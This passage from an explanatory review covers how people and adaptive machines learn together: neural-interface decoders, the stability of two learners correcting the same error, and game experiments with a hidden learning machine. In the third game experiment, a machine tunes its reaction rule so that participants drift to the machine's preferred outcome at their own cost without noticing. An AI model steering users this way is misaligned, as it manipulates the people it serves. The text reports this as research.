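Some doubt that most aircraft need continuous adaptation. Designers can instead choose a few fixed gains and switch between them according to the flight conditions. Such a controller cannot mistake noise for oscillation, but it offers less protection against unexpected damage because its designers must foresee the conditions it will meet. NASA has still pursued the adaptive approach. *50 Years Later, the X-15 Is Still a Platform for Knowledge*, published by NASA, describes an adaptive controller that borrows concepts from the X-15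 and was planned for the Space Launch System, a large rocket.

A display could show the hidden loss of authority more directly. In the 20-degree surface example, an indicator of surface movement would read 5, 10 and then 20 degrees while the aircraft's response stayed the same. On the X-15, Adams could have learned of the problem at least a minute before he reported the spin if a light had shown that the automatic thrusters were off. The light would also have added one more warning when he was already dealing with two malfunction lights, a failed damper and a demanding tracking task.

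## Can a person and an adaptive interface learn together without destabilising each other?

A person and an adaptive interface can learn together as long as their combined corrections are not too large. In a 14-person experiment, participants tracked a target better when the interface adapted slowly. It is harder to tell how much of the improvement came from the people, because the interface was also improving.

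The X-15's adaptive controller changed how far the tail surfaces moved, but pushing the stick right still rolled the aircraft right. The interfaces in this section can also change which of a person's movements produces which effect.

### Turning signals into movement

These interfaces record muscle activity, brain activity or body movement. A program called a decoder turns the recording into the movement of a cursor or a device. Some body-machine interfaces, for example, let people with limited movement steer a powered wheelchair, as *The dynamics of motor learning through the formation of internal models* describes. The simplest decoders multiply each signal by a weight and add the results. With two muscles, a decoder might use

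cursor speed = 0.5 × muscle 1 − 0.5 × muscle 2

With 64 electrodes and a cursor that moves in two dimensions, there are 128 weights.

People can learn even arbitrary mappings of this kind, according to *Creating new functional circuits for action via brain-machine interfaces*. Madduri (2024), in *Modeling and Shaping Human-Machine Interactions in Closed-loop, Co-adaptive Neural Interfaces*, gives two reasons for letting the decoder adapt too: learning a mapping can take hours or days, and brain implants may pick up different neurons from one day to the next. But decoder adaptation is not enough by itself. Madduri cites a study of 168 new users of an interface that read brain activity through the scalp, in which 22 per cent could not control it efficiently even with an adaptive decoder.

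The decoder usually needs an estimate of what the person was trying to do in order to refit its weights. In a tracking task, this estimate can be based on the assumption that the person wanted to move towards the target. *Guiding functional reorganization of motor redundancy using a body-machine interface* points out that this method may fail when the person's goal is unclear. Someone who is resting or trying out movements would give the decoder misleading examples.

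### When two learners correct the same error

Suppose a cursor keeps landing 10 cm to the left of where the user wants it. After each attempt, the user aims further right to remove a share a of the error, and the decoder shifts its output to remove a share b. If both respond to the same attempt, then

next error = (1 − a − b) × error

| User's share a | Decoder's share b | Error from attempt to attempt |
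|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 10, 5, 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 10, 0, 0 |
| 1.2 | 0 | 10, −2, 0.4 |
| 1.2 | 1.2 | 10, −14, 19.6 |

If two learners each correct half of the same error at the same time, they eliminate it in one step. A learner that corrects 1.2 times the error overshoots a little but would converge alone. If two such learners correct the error simultaneously, they multiply it by −1.4 at each step, so it grows in magnitude.

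The error shrinks only if a + b is between 0 and 2, so which values of b are safe for the decoder depends on the user's a. A decoder with b = 1 reduces the error when the user corrects 0.6 of it, but not when the user corrects 1.2 times the error, because a + b is then 2.2.

The user and decoder would solve the problem by taking turns. If the decoder waits and corrects only the error that remains after the user adapts, the original error is multiplied by (1 − a)(1 − b), where a and b are the shares each corrects. This factor is 0.04 when both shares are 1.2. Real decoders often keep their weights fixed between updates, which gives the user time to respond. But a decoder that learns from data recorded before the user adapted may correct an error that no longer exists.

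Delay makes the safe range smaller. If both learners respond to the error from the attempt before last, the sum of the two shares has to stay below 1 instead of 2. With a = b = 0.5, the pair that did best in the table, the error now goes 10, 10, 0, −10, −10, 0, 10 and keeps repeating.

Noise can make the cursor unsteady even when the pair is stable. If both learners respond to the same noisy reading, the formula given earlier for a constant learning rate, α/(2 − α), applies with α as the sum of their shares. One learner with a share of 0.75 leaves 0.6 times the noise variance, but two such learners leave 3 times the variance, so the cursor is much less steady even though neither learner has changed its behaviour.

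With several dimensions, a decoder may be stable with the user in one direction but not in another. Suppose a user corrects 0.5 of a horizontal error and 1.3 of a vertical one, and the decoder corrects 0.8 of both. Each round of corrections multiplies the horizontal error by −0.3, so it dies out, and the vertical error by −1.1, so it grows. A decoder with a single learning rate therefore has to learn slowly enough to remain stable in the direction in which the user corrects most strongly.

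### Could a fixed decoder do just as well?

If adaptation carries these risks, a designer might prefer to choose a good fixed decoder and leave the learning to the user. In *Encoder-Decoder Optimization for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Merel, Pianto and colleagues (2015) showed that, under certain assumptions, co-adaptation cannot beat the best fixed decoder combined with optimal learning by the user.

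Suppose a person can control a cursor by moving a hand sideways, which feels natural, or up and down, which gives a cleaner signal. The designer can fit the decoder to either movement. The table gives invented average errors for each combination of movement and decoder.

| User's movement | Decoder for sideways movement | Decoder for up-and-down movement |
|---|---|---|
| Sideways | 4 | 9 |
| Up and down | 9 | 1 |

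Co-adaptation can end only in one of these four cells, all of which have an error of at least 1. A designer who knows the table can supply the up-and-down decoder from the start. The user then begins with an error of 9 and reduces it to 1 by learning to move up and down.

Co-adaptation might not get that far if it starts with sideways movement and a matching decoder, where the error is 4. If the user or the decoder switches alone, the error rises to 9, so both may stay as they are. Real changes can be gradual, which makes such traps easier to escape. When Merel and colleagues optimised the user and decoder by computer from different random starting points, performance always reached the same level.

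For the result to hold in the case that Merel and colleagues worked out, the designer must know how noisy each signal is and which patterns of activity the user can learn, and the noise properties must not change. The user must want to minimise the same squared error as the designer and must find the best response to whatever decoder they receive. The analysis covers signals that depend linearly on the user's intention and are decoded by a Kalman filter. It compares performance after learning has finished and does not account for how long learning takes.

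Merel and colleagues also tested whether people can learn an unnatural decoder. Four people moved their arms in front of a camera, and a computer turned the movements into six noisy channels of simulated brain activity. In one condition, sideways movement of the right hand drove a noisier channel and vertical movement drove a cleaner one. Participants used a decoder fitted to their natural movements and one the researchers had calculated in advance to exploit the cleaner channel. After a few minutes of exploration, they usually reached more targets with the calculated decoder. The main exceptions were two people whose natural movements already used a cleaner channel.

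All four people used the natural decoder first, so practice could have favoured the calculated one. Two more people alternated between the decoders and also did better with the calculated one. Both decoders were fixed, so the experiment shows that people can learn a well-chosen decoder but does not show that such a decoder matches or beats an adaptive one.

Adaptation can still help when the assumptions fail. If the clean channel's error rises from 1 to 6, the best combination becomes sideways movement with the sideways decoder, which has an error of 4. A user with the fixed up-and-down decoder can do no better than 6. A designer who doesn't know how noisy the channels are may also choose the wrong decoder initially. Merel and colleagues respond, correctly, that adaptive decoders rely on similar assumptions about the user without stating them, but an adaptive decoder can at least use evidence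 gathered after the design is finished.

*Co-adaptive learning over a countable space* (2016) claims that, under mild assumptions, co-adaptation can outperform learning with a fixed decoder. The two claims are compatible if the fixed decoder is not the best possible one.

### Simulating fast and slow learners

The arithmetic above gives a limit on how fast two learners can adapt together, but doesn't show which combination of speeds works best. De Santis (2021), in *A Framework for Optimizing Co-adaptation in Body-Machine Interfaces*, simulated 400 pairings of 20 user learning rates with 20 interface learning rates.

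The simulated user controlled a two-dimensional cursor with eight body signals, so many movements had little or no effect on the cursor. The user learned to repeat movements that had an effect. The interface adjusted its map to fit the user's most common movements, without any information about the user's goal. De Santis ran each combination 20 times for 40,000 steps, the equivalent of 10 to 15 minutes of use.

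De Santis measured the angle between the movements the user made most and the movements the interface could read. If someone moves in a single direction at 40 degrees to those the interface reads, only 59 per cent of the variance in their movement reaches the cursor, compared with 96 per cent at 11.5 degrees.

The final angle averaged at least 40 degrees with a fixed map, whatever the user's learning rate. With an adaptive map, it averaged 11.5 degrees over all combinations of user and interface learning rates. When the two rates were equal, the average was only 0.87 degrees and convergence was quickest. The worst results came from pairing a fast interface with a very slow user, or a slow interface with a very fast user.

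If the user's learning rate is unknown, De Santis recommends an interface learning rate of about 0.001. At 50 samples per second, this bases the map on roughly the last 20 seconds of movement. A rate of 0.1 would base it on the last fifth of a second, which is shorter than most arm movements, so the map would keep changing to suit whatever the user had just done. The lower rate wastes some time and may lead to a less efficient map, but it avoids the risk that the interface adapts too fast for it and the user to settle at all.

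De Santis notes that Igual and colleagues had found the opposite in a reaching task using muscle signals, where unequal rates were more likely to lead to a stable result. We can't tell from the simple error equation which ratio of rates is best, because only the sum of the two shares matters in it. The best ratio probably depends on how the user and the interface learn.

The simulated user was realistic in how it followed changes in people's movement patterns. When De Santis fed it recorded movements from ten people, its average error was about 12 degrees. But it did not react to the confusion that a changing map can cause. A real person might notice that a familiar movement no longer works and try something else, or stop trusting the interface.

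De Santis describes the simulations as empirical proof that co-adaptation is superior to learning by the user alone, but they support this only for the fixed map that the user started with. Merel and colleagues' claim concerns the best fixed map, which De Santis did not include. Part of the smaller angle also comes from the interface moving towards the user. However, simulated users generally changed their movements more with an adaptive interface than with a fixed one, so the interface's movement does not explain the whole reduction.

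### Tracking a target with forearm muscles

Madduri tested decoder learning rates on 14 volunteers, who had an average age of 23 and no known motor disorders. Each wore a patch of 64 electrodes on one forearm and tensed their muscles to make a cursor follow a target that moved unpredictably in two dimensions.

Every trial began with random decoder weights, so participants had little control at first. About every 20 seconds, the computer calculated which weights would have worked best for the muscle activity it had just recorded, assuming that the participant had been trying to reach the target. It then moved the weights a quarter of the way towards that solution in the slow decoder and three-quarters of the way in the fast one.

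The weights minimised a cost that in outline was

cost = tracking error + penalty × size of the weights

The penalty on large weights, which Madduri calls decoder effort, was ten times as high in some trials as in others. Together with two kinds of random starting weights, this made eight conditions. Each participant completed a five-minute trial in every condition, took a break and repeated all eight.

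Tracking error fell between the first and last 30 seconds of a trial. It fell significantly more with the slow decoder, even though that decoder kept more of its useless starting weights. After five updates, those weights still made up 24 per cent of the slow decoder but only 0.1 per cent of the fast one. Neither the kind of starting weights nor the penalty reliably affected how much tracking improved.

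Madduri suggests that slow adaptation protects the decoder from random changes in muscle activity and effort. As a rough estimate from the noise formula, if the user's behaviour were steady, the slow decoder would retain one-seventh of the random variance in each new fit and the fast one three-fifths, about four times as much. The fast decoder also gives the user less time to learn one mapping before the next replaces it. The tracking scores alone don't show whether the extra noise or the shorter learning time matters more.

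The experiment compared only two rates. In pilot tests, Madduri had also tried a decoder that moved halfway each time, and its effect was not significantly different from the slow decoder's. The results therefore suggest avoiding very fast adaptation, but they do not suggest that slower is always better. An extremely slow decoder would have kept its random weights for most of a five-minute trial.

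### How a decoder's settings can change the user's effort

To predict what the settings would do, Madduri treated the user and the decoder as two players in a game. Both want the cursor on the target, and each also tries to limit its own effort. In the simplest version, the user turns the desired position into muscle activity with strength E, and the decoder multiplies that activity by a gain D. The cursor reaches the target exactly when D × E = 1. The two costs are

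user's cost = (1 − D·E)² + p·E²

decoder's cost = (1 − D·E)² + q·D²

Here p and q are the penalties on the person's and the decoder's effort, respectively. When neither side can lower its own cost by changing alone, the remaining error 1 − D·E equals √(p·q), and the ratio D/E equals √(p/q). The table shows the effect of raising q tenfold with p fixed at 0.01.

| Decoder's penalty q | Decoder's gain D | User's strength E | Share of the distance covered |
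|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 99% |
| 0.1 | 0.55 | 1.75 | 97% |

The user has to produce about three-quarters more muscle activity for each movement, but the cursor gets almost as close to the target. The difference would barely show in the tracking error, though the user might find the interface much more tiring.

The penalties also affect stability. Without them, the two learners' corrections add up, as in the earlier example, so a pair becomes unstable if each learner corrects 1.2 times the error. Madduri analysed the case in which both penalties are 0.5. Near the solution, each learner's correction then has its own limit, and the same pair would converge. But the cursor would cover only half the distance to the target, which is far too much accuracy to give up for stability.

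In the experiment, the higher penalty produced smaller decoder weights, as expected. Madduri reports that it also affected users' effort as the model predicted, without changing performance. Madduri had used pilot tests to choose two penalties that would not affect tracking error, so the unchanged performance is less surprising.

The computer recorded the decoder's weights, but what the participants learned was harder to measure. For each 20-second period, Madduri estimated how a participant's muscle activity depended on the target's position and speed and on the cursor's errors. When the decoder processed muscle activity reconstructed from these estimates, its output accounted for about three-quarters of the variation in the cursor's actual position and speed. The estimates changed within and between trials, which suggests that the participants were adapting too.

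In *Predicting and Shaping Human-Machine Interactions in Closed-loop, Co-adaptive Neural Interfaces*, Madduri, Yamagami and colleagues conclude that their framework predicted the outcome of co-adaptation and showed how an interface can shape its user's behaviour. Gillam (2026) reports in *UW research team applies game theory to create a new framework*, a University of Washington news article, that the study has since appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. Orsborn, one of the study's senior authors, says in the article that designers of such interfaces previously had no principled method. Orsborn is a scientific adviser to Meta's research division, which helped to fund the work.

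Waggoner (2026) disputes part of this conclusion in *On the Identifiability of User Adaptation in Co-Adaptive Neural Interfaces*, arguing that the estimates describe how the user and decoder behave together but do not in general identify how the user adapts. Suppose the decoder halves its gain and the user's muscle activity doubles. The user may have learned the new gain, or may be following the same rule as before, which is to tense the muscle until the cursor moves fast enough, as the X-15 pilots did with the stick. The recordings could look much the same in both cases.

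A designer who only wants to predict the cursor's movement may not need to know which explanation is right. But a therapist who hopes that an interface will teach a patient to use a weakened muscle needs evidence that the patient has learned something, and not just reacted to the current decoder.

### What the user can still do when the decoder stops adapting

Good performance during co-adaptation can come from a skilled user, a well-fitted decoder or both. The game's equation shows why we can't tell which from the final score. If D and E both start at 0.5, the cursor covers only a quarter of the distance to the target.

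| Who adapted | Final D | Final E | Distance covered with the final decoder | Distance covered with the original decoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoder only | 2 | 0.5 | 100% | 25% |
| User only | 0.5 | 2 | 100% | 100% |
| Both equally | 1 | 1 | 100% | 50% |

Freezing the final decoder would test whether performance depends on continued adaptation. In this example all three users would pass, including the one who learned nothing. Giving them back the original decoder would show how much they had changed, although a user who had learned a great deal might still do badly if that learning suited the final decoder. Researchers would need both tests, and would have to keep the second short so that users did not relearn the original decoder.

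In each of Madduri's tracking trials, the decoder started with new random weights and kept adapting. The participant and decoder, as a pair, improved within five minutes, but the scores don't show whether a participant could have kept up that performance with a frozen decoder, or whether any skill remained the next day.

*X2T* (2022), which describes a typing interface that learns from its users' feedback, separated the two kinds of learning in another way. The researchers trained and tested the adaptive interface on inputs that people had produced while using an ordinary version. It performed worse on these than on inputs that people had produced while using the adaptive version. Users had therefore adapted their inputs to the adaptive interface in ways that improved its performance. But the comparison used recorded inputs, and people might have corrected themselves if they had seen the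 results. Madduri notes that a decoder's performance on recorded data does not necessarily predict its performance in live use.

The best evidence for lasting skill comes from brain interfaces. Madduri's review describes experiments by Ganguly and Carmena in which the decoder and the recorded neurons stayed the same. Performance improved with practice and returned quickly each day, and the neurons settled into a stable pattern of activity. Orsborn and colleagues later found stable patterns in animals even though the decoder had adapted. The animals' skill also returned quickly each day and resisted interference from other tasks. Silversmith and colleagues reported a similar result in one person, who then learned to add a mouse click without losing control of the cursor.

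These findings suggest that a person can still acquire a durable skill during co-adaptation. In Orsborn's experiments, however, stable brain activity and good performance were only correlated, and a decoder that had almost stopped changing could have produced both. To find out whether co-adaptation builds more skill than a fixed decoder, researchers would have to train one group with an adaptive decoder and another with a fixed one, then test both groups days later on the same unfamiliar decoder.

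## Where do a learning person and a learning machine settle when their goals differ?

The outcome depends mainly on how the machine adapts. In one set of experiments, people did better when the machine reacted to them faster. But when the machine learned which way of reacting gave it the best results, it drew people towards the outcome that best met its own goal.

The user and the decoder in the previous section both worked to put the cursor on the target. When goals differ, no single outcome is best for both sides. Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden point out in *The Stability of Human/Machine Learning Dynamics* that a single learner that settles has at least reached a local optimum, where no small change would improve its result. This is no longer guaranteed when each learner's result also depends on what the other does.

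### A game against a hidden machine

Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden (2023), in *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria*, recruited people online for a simple game. The participant moves a mouse or a finger sideways to choose a number h, from −1 at the left edge of the window to 1 at the right. A bar on the screen shows the participant's cost, and the only instruction is to keep the bar as small as possible. The cost also depends on a number m, which the machine chooses and the participant never sees. The machine has a cost of its own:

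person's cost = h²/2 + 7m²/30 − hm/3 + 2h/15 − 22m/75 + 12/125

machine's cost = m²/2 − hm + h²

The person's cost is zero at h = 0.1 and m = 0.7, and the machine's is zero at h = 0 and m = 0. Each controls only one of the two numbers, so neither can reach its best outcome alone.

The person and the machine might settle at a Nash equilibrium, a pair of actions from which neither can lower its cost by changing its own action alone. If the machine's action m stays fixed, the person's cost is lowest when their action h is m/3 − 2/15. If h stays fixed, the machine's cost is lowest at m = h. Both conditions hold only when h and m are −0.2.

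A Stackelberg equilibrium arises when one side, the leader, chooses its action knowing how the other will respond. A person who leads this game knows that m will end up equal to h. Replacing m with h in the person's cost gives

0.4h² − 0.16h + 0.096

which is lowest at h = 0.2.

| Outcome | h | m | Person's cost | Machine's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person's optimum | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.185 |
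| Machine's optimum | 0 | 0 | 0.096 | 0 |
| Nash equilibrium | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0.144 | 0.020 |
| Stackelberg equilibrium, person leading | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.080 | 0.020 |

Leading reduces the person's cost by almost half compared with the Nash equilibrium, and the machine's cost is the same in both.

### Faster reactions help the person

In the first experiment, the machine repeatedly moved m part of the way towards h:

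m(next) = m + α(h − m)

This is gradient descent, which takes small steps in the direction that lowers the cost. The adaptation rate α took seven values between 0 and 1. The computer recorded data 60 times a second. If the machine updates equally often, it closes half the gap between m and h in about 4 seconds when α is 0.003, and in about a tenth of a second when α is 0.1. When α is 1, the next update sets m equal to h.

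Twenty people each played 14 trials of 40 seconds, two at each rate in random order. The computer reversed left and right in half of the trials on average, so participants could not memorise the best position. At the slowest rate, their actions did not differ reliably from the Nash equilibrium. As the rate increased, their actions shifted towards the Stackelberg equilibrium, and at the fastest rate did not differ reliably from it.

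This happens because people find a good position by moving and watching the bar. If someone at the Nash equilibrium moves 0.1 to the right and m stays at −0.2, the cost rises from 0.144 to 0.149, so the move looks like a mistake. If m follows to −0.1, the cost falls to 0.116, so the person keeps going and eventually reaches h = 0.2.

With a rate of 0.003, the bar would be larger than before for about 0.9 seconds after this move and then smaller. A person would go back if they judged the move immediately, but would discover that it shrinks the bar if they waited longer. The outcome therefore depends on how fast the machine reacts compared with how long the person waits before judging a move.

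Chasnov and colleagues note that if people adjusted h by gradient descent as if m were fixed, changing the rate would not move the equilibrium. The shift is therefore evidence that people respond to what the bar does, including the part caused by the machine's reaction.

The rates between 0 and 1 test adaptation better than the two extremes do. At a rate of 0, the machine did not adapt. The researchers had set m to −0.2, its value in the Nash equilibrium, so participants only had to find the best h for a constant m. If they had fixed m at 0 instead, the best h would have been −0.13. At a rate of 1, the machine followed another fixed rule, m = h. At the rates in between, a simulated person who tried small movements and kept those that lowered the cost reproduced the gradual shift.

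Even at the intermediate rates, the machine's rule for updating m never changed, so m was a hidden part of the state of a stationary system, in the terms of the first section. A machine that always copies h is easy to learn, which may explain why fast adaptation helped people here but hurt them in Madduri's tracking experiment, where the fast decoder kept replacing one mapping with another.

### A machine that estimates how the person responds

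In the second experiment, the machine's rule did change. Another 20 people played 20 trials of 20 seconds each. Within a trial, the machine followed a rule of the form

m = L·h + a constant

where the slope L sets how strongly the machine reacts to the person. The trials came in pairs that differed only in the constant, which let the machine measure how the person's action changed when its own did.

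If L is 1 and the constant is zero, the best choice is h = 0.2, which makes m 0.2 too. Adding 0.12 to the constant changes the best h to 0.18 and m to 0.30. The person's action has fallen by 0.02 while the machine's has risen by 0.10, so the machine estimates the slope of the person's policy as −0.2. It then calculates which slope of its own would give it the lowest cost if the person kept that policy:

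L(next) = (1 − 2s) / (1 − s)

where s is the estimate. With s = −0.2, the new slope is 1.4/1.2, or 1.17.

The person now faces a different rule, so they change their policy. If people respond perfectly, the machine's slope rises from 1 to 1.17, 1.26, 1.30 and on towards 1.35, while the person's slope approaches −0.54. At these limits, each side's expectation of how the other will react is correct, and each responds as well as it can given that expectation. Game theorists call this a consistent conjectural variations equilibrium, and here it is at h = 0.276 and m = 0.373.

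By the tenth pair of trials, the slopes of both policies had moved reliably away from their starting values and did not differ reliably from the predicted ones. The actions had moved toward the prediction but still differed from it (P = 0.02), and Chasnov and colleagues describe the shift as significant in policies but not in actions. Their test statistics imply that the average person's action moved about two-thirds of the way from 0.2 to 0.276.

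In this game, a machine that models the person does worse than one that simply copies them. At the predicted equilibrium, the machine's cost has risen from 0.020 to 0.043, while the person's has fallen from 0.080 to 0.060. The machine chooses each new slope as the best response to the person's current policy, without accounting for how the person will adapt to the new slope. A steeper slope raises m more for every move to the right. Since a higher m reduces the person's cost, the person moves further right, which increases the machine's cost.

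### A machine that learns by trying out its own rules

The third experiment took the person's adaptation into account without modelling it. The machine again followed a rule for 20 seconds at a time, but now the constant was always zero and the two trials in each pair differed in the slope:

m = L·h

The machine started with L = 1. It compared its own cost in the two trials and adjusted L in the direction that reduced that cost. The table shows what happens at different slopes if the person always finds the best h.

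| Slope L | Person's best h | Resulting m | Person's cost | Machine's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.080 | 0.020 |
| 0.8 | 0.132 | 0.106 | 0.089 | 0.009 |
| 0.6 | 0.056 | 0.033 | 0.095 | 0.002 |
| 5/11 (0.455) | 0 | 0 | 0.096 | 0 |

Each reduction in L benefits the machine until the person's best choice is the machine's optimum. Game theorists call the result a reverse Stackelberg equilibrium when a leader chooses a rule for reacting instead of a single action.

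The participants' actions moved most of the way to the machine's optimum. At the end, they differed reliably from the starting equilibrium but not from that optimum (P = 0.07). The test statistics imply an average h of about 0.04 and an average slope of about 0.53, which was still reliably above 5/11. Some of the remaining gap was to be expected, because even if people had responded perfectly, the machine's learning rule would have lowered the slope only to about 0.47 by the tenth pair.

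Failing to find a difference from the machine's optimum is weak evidence that people had reached it. Their average action was still 0.7 standard deviations away, and the sample may have been smaller than the 20 participants the paper reports. In tests of this kind, the t-value divided by the effect size is roughly the square root of the number of data points. That ratio is about 3 throughout this experiment, which suggests about ten data points. It is much more certain that people moved away from the starting point, because the movement was large compared with the differences between people.

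Chasnov and colleagues also started the machine with a slope of zero, gave it nine different optima and replaced the quadratic costs with non-quadratic ones. In each case, people's actions shifted towards the machine's optimum.

### Why responding well doesn't protect people

At the machine's optimum, the person can't make the bar smaller by moving. Starting from h = 0, a small move x to the right directly adds 2x/15 to the person's cost. It also raises m by L·x, which lowers the cost by 22L·x/75. At L = 5/11 these two effects cancel, and any larger move in either direction increases the cost. For example, a move of 0.1 raises it from 0.096 to 0.100. The bar would disappear at h = 0.1 if m were 0.7, but the machine sets m to only 0.045 there.

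The person therefore makes the best available choice at every stage, but the machine determines which choices are available. In this game, the machine ends up with the rule with slope 5/11, which is the worst of its kind for the person. At any slope, the person can choose h = 0, which makes m zero and the cost 0.096. At every slope except 5/11, some other position gives a lower cost.

The loss is easy to overlook. Moving from the starting equilibrium to the machine's optimum raises the person's cost from 0.080 to 0.096. The bar showed the square root of the cost, so it would have grown by only about 10 per cent over nearly seven minutes of play. The person would also still be better off than at the Nash equilibrium, where the cost is 0.144, so the move is "at the person's expense" only relative to the starting equilibrium.

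A machine with a different optimum could do more harm. If its optimum were h = m = −0.5, a rule through that point with a slope of −0.56 would make −0.5 the person's best choice, at a cost of 0.276, almost twice the cost at the Nash equilibrium. With the quadratic costs, the optima that Chasnov and colleagues tested all lay within 0.1 of zero in each direction. With the other costs, the machine's optimum was at h = m = 0.5, but that game's Nash equilibrium was nearby, at about h = 0.59 and m = 0.53. The results therefore don't show whether people would follow a machine to an outcome so much worse for them. Outside the laboratory, people can also stop using a machine that leaves them worse off.

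People could resist by not adjusting to the machine, even when adjusting would lower their immediate cost. Suppose someone stays at h = 0.2 whatever the machine does. The machine's cost is then lowest at L = 1, so it returns there after trying other slopes, and the person's cost stays near 0.080. When the machine tries a slope of 0.8, this person's cost is 0.091, compared with 0.089 for someone who adjusts. Accepting an extra 0.002 for one trial prevents a lasting increase of 0.016.

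In the section on old strategies, persistence made sense when the new conditions would not last. Here it makes sense because the machine is learning from the person, so persisting changes what the machine learns. But a person would need to know that, and participants saw only a bar that they had been told to keep small at every moment. Chasnov and colleagues accept that people could reduce the machine's advantage by reasoning about its policy, although a machine could then reason one level further, and so on, but they saw no sign of this escalation.

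### Showing people more can leave them worse off

If people settle in a poor position because they know too little, a more informative display should help. In *Effect of Adaptation Rate and Cost Display in a Human-AI Interaction Game*, Isa, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested two displays in a similar game. One showed the person's current cost as the size of a circle. The other showed a grid of 49 shaded dots around the cursor, with lighter dots where the cost would be lower.

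The machine again used gradient descent, at five rates from 0 to 1. With the circle, 30 people played each of three versions, in which the person, the machine or both controlled two numbers instead of one. Another 30 people used the dots in the version where both controlled two. When the machine adapted faster, people again moved from the Nash equilibrium towards the Stackelberg equilibrium, which lowered their cost and left the machine's roughly unchanged. But people who saw the dots ended up closer to the Nash equilibrium than those who saw the circle.

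The dots showed the cost of nearby positions if the machine's action stayed the same, but the machine adjusts its action when the person moves. In the original game, a person at the Stackelberg equilibrium has a cost of 0.080, and such a map would show 0.058 at a position 0.1 to the left. Once the machine has adjusted, the real cost there is 0.084. Someone who keeps moving towards the lightest dot will stop only at the Nash equilibrium, where the map shows no improvement in any direction.

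Participants also judged the circle by its size and the dots by their brightness, and the computer took 60 samples a second with the circle but 24 with the dots. If the machine updated once per sample, it adapted two and a half times more slowly with the dots at every rate between 0 and 1, and that alone would move people towards the Nash equilibrium. A fair comparison would keep the machine's updates per second the same for both displays. A better display might also show the cost after the machine's reaction, although its designer would have to know how the machine reacts.

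### Finding what the person wants from their actions

A machine can also use its reactions to find the outcome that is best for the person. *A Learning Algorithm That Attains the Human Optimum* (Isa, Ratliff and Burden, 2025) describes a machine that searches for the minimum of a person's cost function. The machine doesn't know the function and observes only the person's actions and its own.

The machine keeps an estimate of the best h and the best m. In one trial, it holds m at its estimate and takes the person's response as its new estimate of the best h. In the other, it lets m rise and fall with the person's movements. A person who prefers a lower m will then move in the direction that lowers it, and the machine takes the resulting m as its new estimate of the best m.

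The experiments used the cost h²/2 + m²/2, which is zero when h and m are both zero. If the machine starts with the right h but estimates the best m as 0.6, the person leaves h at 0 in the first trial. In the second, m equals h + 0.6, so the person's best choice is h = −0.3, which lowers m to 0.3. The next two trials lower it to 0.15 and 0.075.

Eighty people played the simplest version, ten from each of eight starting points. Three versions with more dimensions had 20 people each. In all of them, the machine's estimates approached the true minimum over ten rounds and closely followed the simulations.

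This cost is easy because the best h is the same for every m. But the method should also work on the cost from the earlier game, where h and m interact. If the person responded perfectly, starting from h = m = 0, the machine's optimum in that game, the successive estimates of the best m would be 0.20, 0.48, 0.65 and 0.72, the last close to the correct 0.7. The person's cost would fall from 0.096 almost to zero. Isa and colleagues report that pilot experiments with costs of this kind also converged, but they don't give the data.

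In both cases, the machine links its action to the person's, and the person responds in their own interest. One machine then adjusts its rule to better meet its own goal, while the other uses the response to estimate what the person prefers. During the first few trials, a person might be unable to tell which machine they face.

### Beyond one mouse and one bar

Most of these results come from games in which each side controls one number. The 2024 experiments also showed the effect of adaptation speed with two numbers, and Isa (2024), in a research poster, reports the same shift between equilibria in simulations with 64 inputs for the person and 128 for the machine. The simulations suggest that the mathematics still works with many dimensions, but the simulated person could estimate how the cost changed in all of them. Real participants found the task harder with two numbers than with one,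 so Isa and colleagues lengthened the two-number trials from 10 to 25 seconds in the 2025 study.

The researchers also gave participants their cost function, which let them calculate the equilibria in advance. Isa and colleagues call this a key limitation of their study and suggest testing assisted walking next, because people tend to minimise their energy use and researchers can measure it. A real user may care about comfort, effort and speed at once and change how much each one matters. Participants in the original experiments received 2 dollars however they played, so a larger bar did not reduce their pay.

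In related experiments involving physical effort, Braun, Ortega and Wolpert (2009, *Nash Equilibria in Multi-Agent Motor Interactions*) had pairs of people play movement versions of the prisoner's dilemma and a rope-pulling game. The pairs mostly reached Nash equilibria. When one person played both roles, one with each hand, they instead found cooperative solutions, which had a better joint outcome.

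*Model predictive game control for personalized and targeted interactive assistance* describes a robot that assisted people's wrist movements while estimating what they were trying to minimise. Twenty people alternated between two-minute trials with assistance and one-minute trials without it. In a representative participant, the robot's estimate settled in about 20 seconds, at what the study calls an apparent Nash equilibrium. The stable estimate shows that the pair had stopped changing, but it is weaker evidence of a Nash equilibrium because it was calculated on the assumption that the person was playing the game in the robot's model.

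People may also behave differently when they know they are facing a learner. In the Stag Hunt, two players can each catch a hare alone or cooperate to catch a more valuable stag. *A dynamic, embodied paradigm to investigate the role of serotonin in decision-making* reports that people took longer to move against computer agents that learned than against agents with fixed strategies. It suggests that they may have been trying to guide the learning agents towards the stag, which would mean they were doing more than responding to the agents' latest rule.

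Averages may hide differences in how well people reason about an opponent's beliefs. *Belief over reward in human and AI competition* measured this ability in its participants. Those who reasoned better also performed better and stayed closer to the predictions of game theory, particularly in roles that gave them more influence over the opponent. In the mouse game, a person with this ability might work out that the machine is learning from them, but they had little evidence because the action was hidden and sessions lasted 10 to 14 minutes.

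Researchers could test this by repeating the third experiment with longer sessions, paying participants according to their total cost, and telling half of them that the machine adjusts its rule after every pair of trials. If the informed participants held their position near h = 0.2 while the others drifted towards zero, it would show that people can resist this kind of steering once they know about it.

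## What changes when the system that changes is an AI model?

An update can make an AI model more accurate and still make its user's decisions worse, because the user has learned when to trust the old version. The 252 participants in one experiment could not tell whether the model had changed. In another experiment, people began to adjust when the advice became much worse, but after ten trials they had recovered only about a quarter of what they had lost.

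AI models mostly give recommendations or answers, and the user decides whether to act on them. The user's internal model of the AI is therefore largely an expectation of when it will be right.

### Four ways an AI system can change

A developer can replace the model with a new version, which is a step change for everyone who receives it. *What Lies Beneath?* (Mohanty, Lim and Luther, 2025) describes Tesla's release of a new test version of its Full Self-Driving software in September 2023. One driver's car suddenly swerved towards the barrier side of a highway at high speed, and the driver had to intervene. Several other drivers reported similar problems. These reports don't show whether the new version was more dangerous overall, but the drivers' experience with the old one had not prepared them for this failure.

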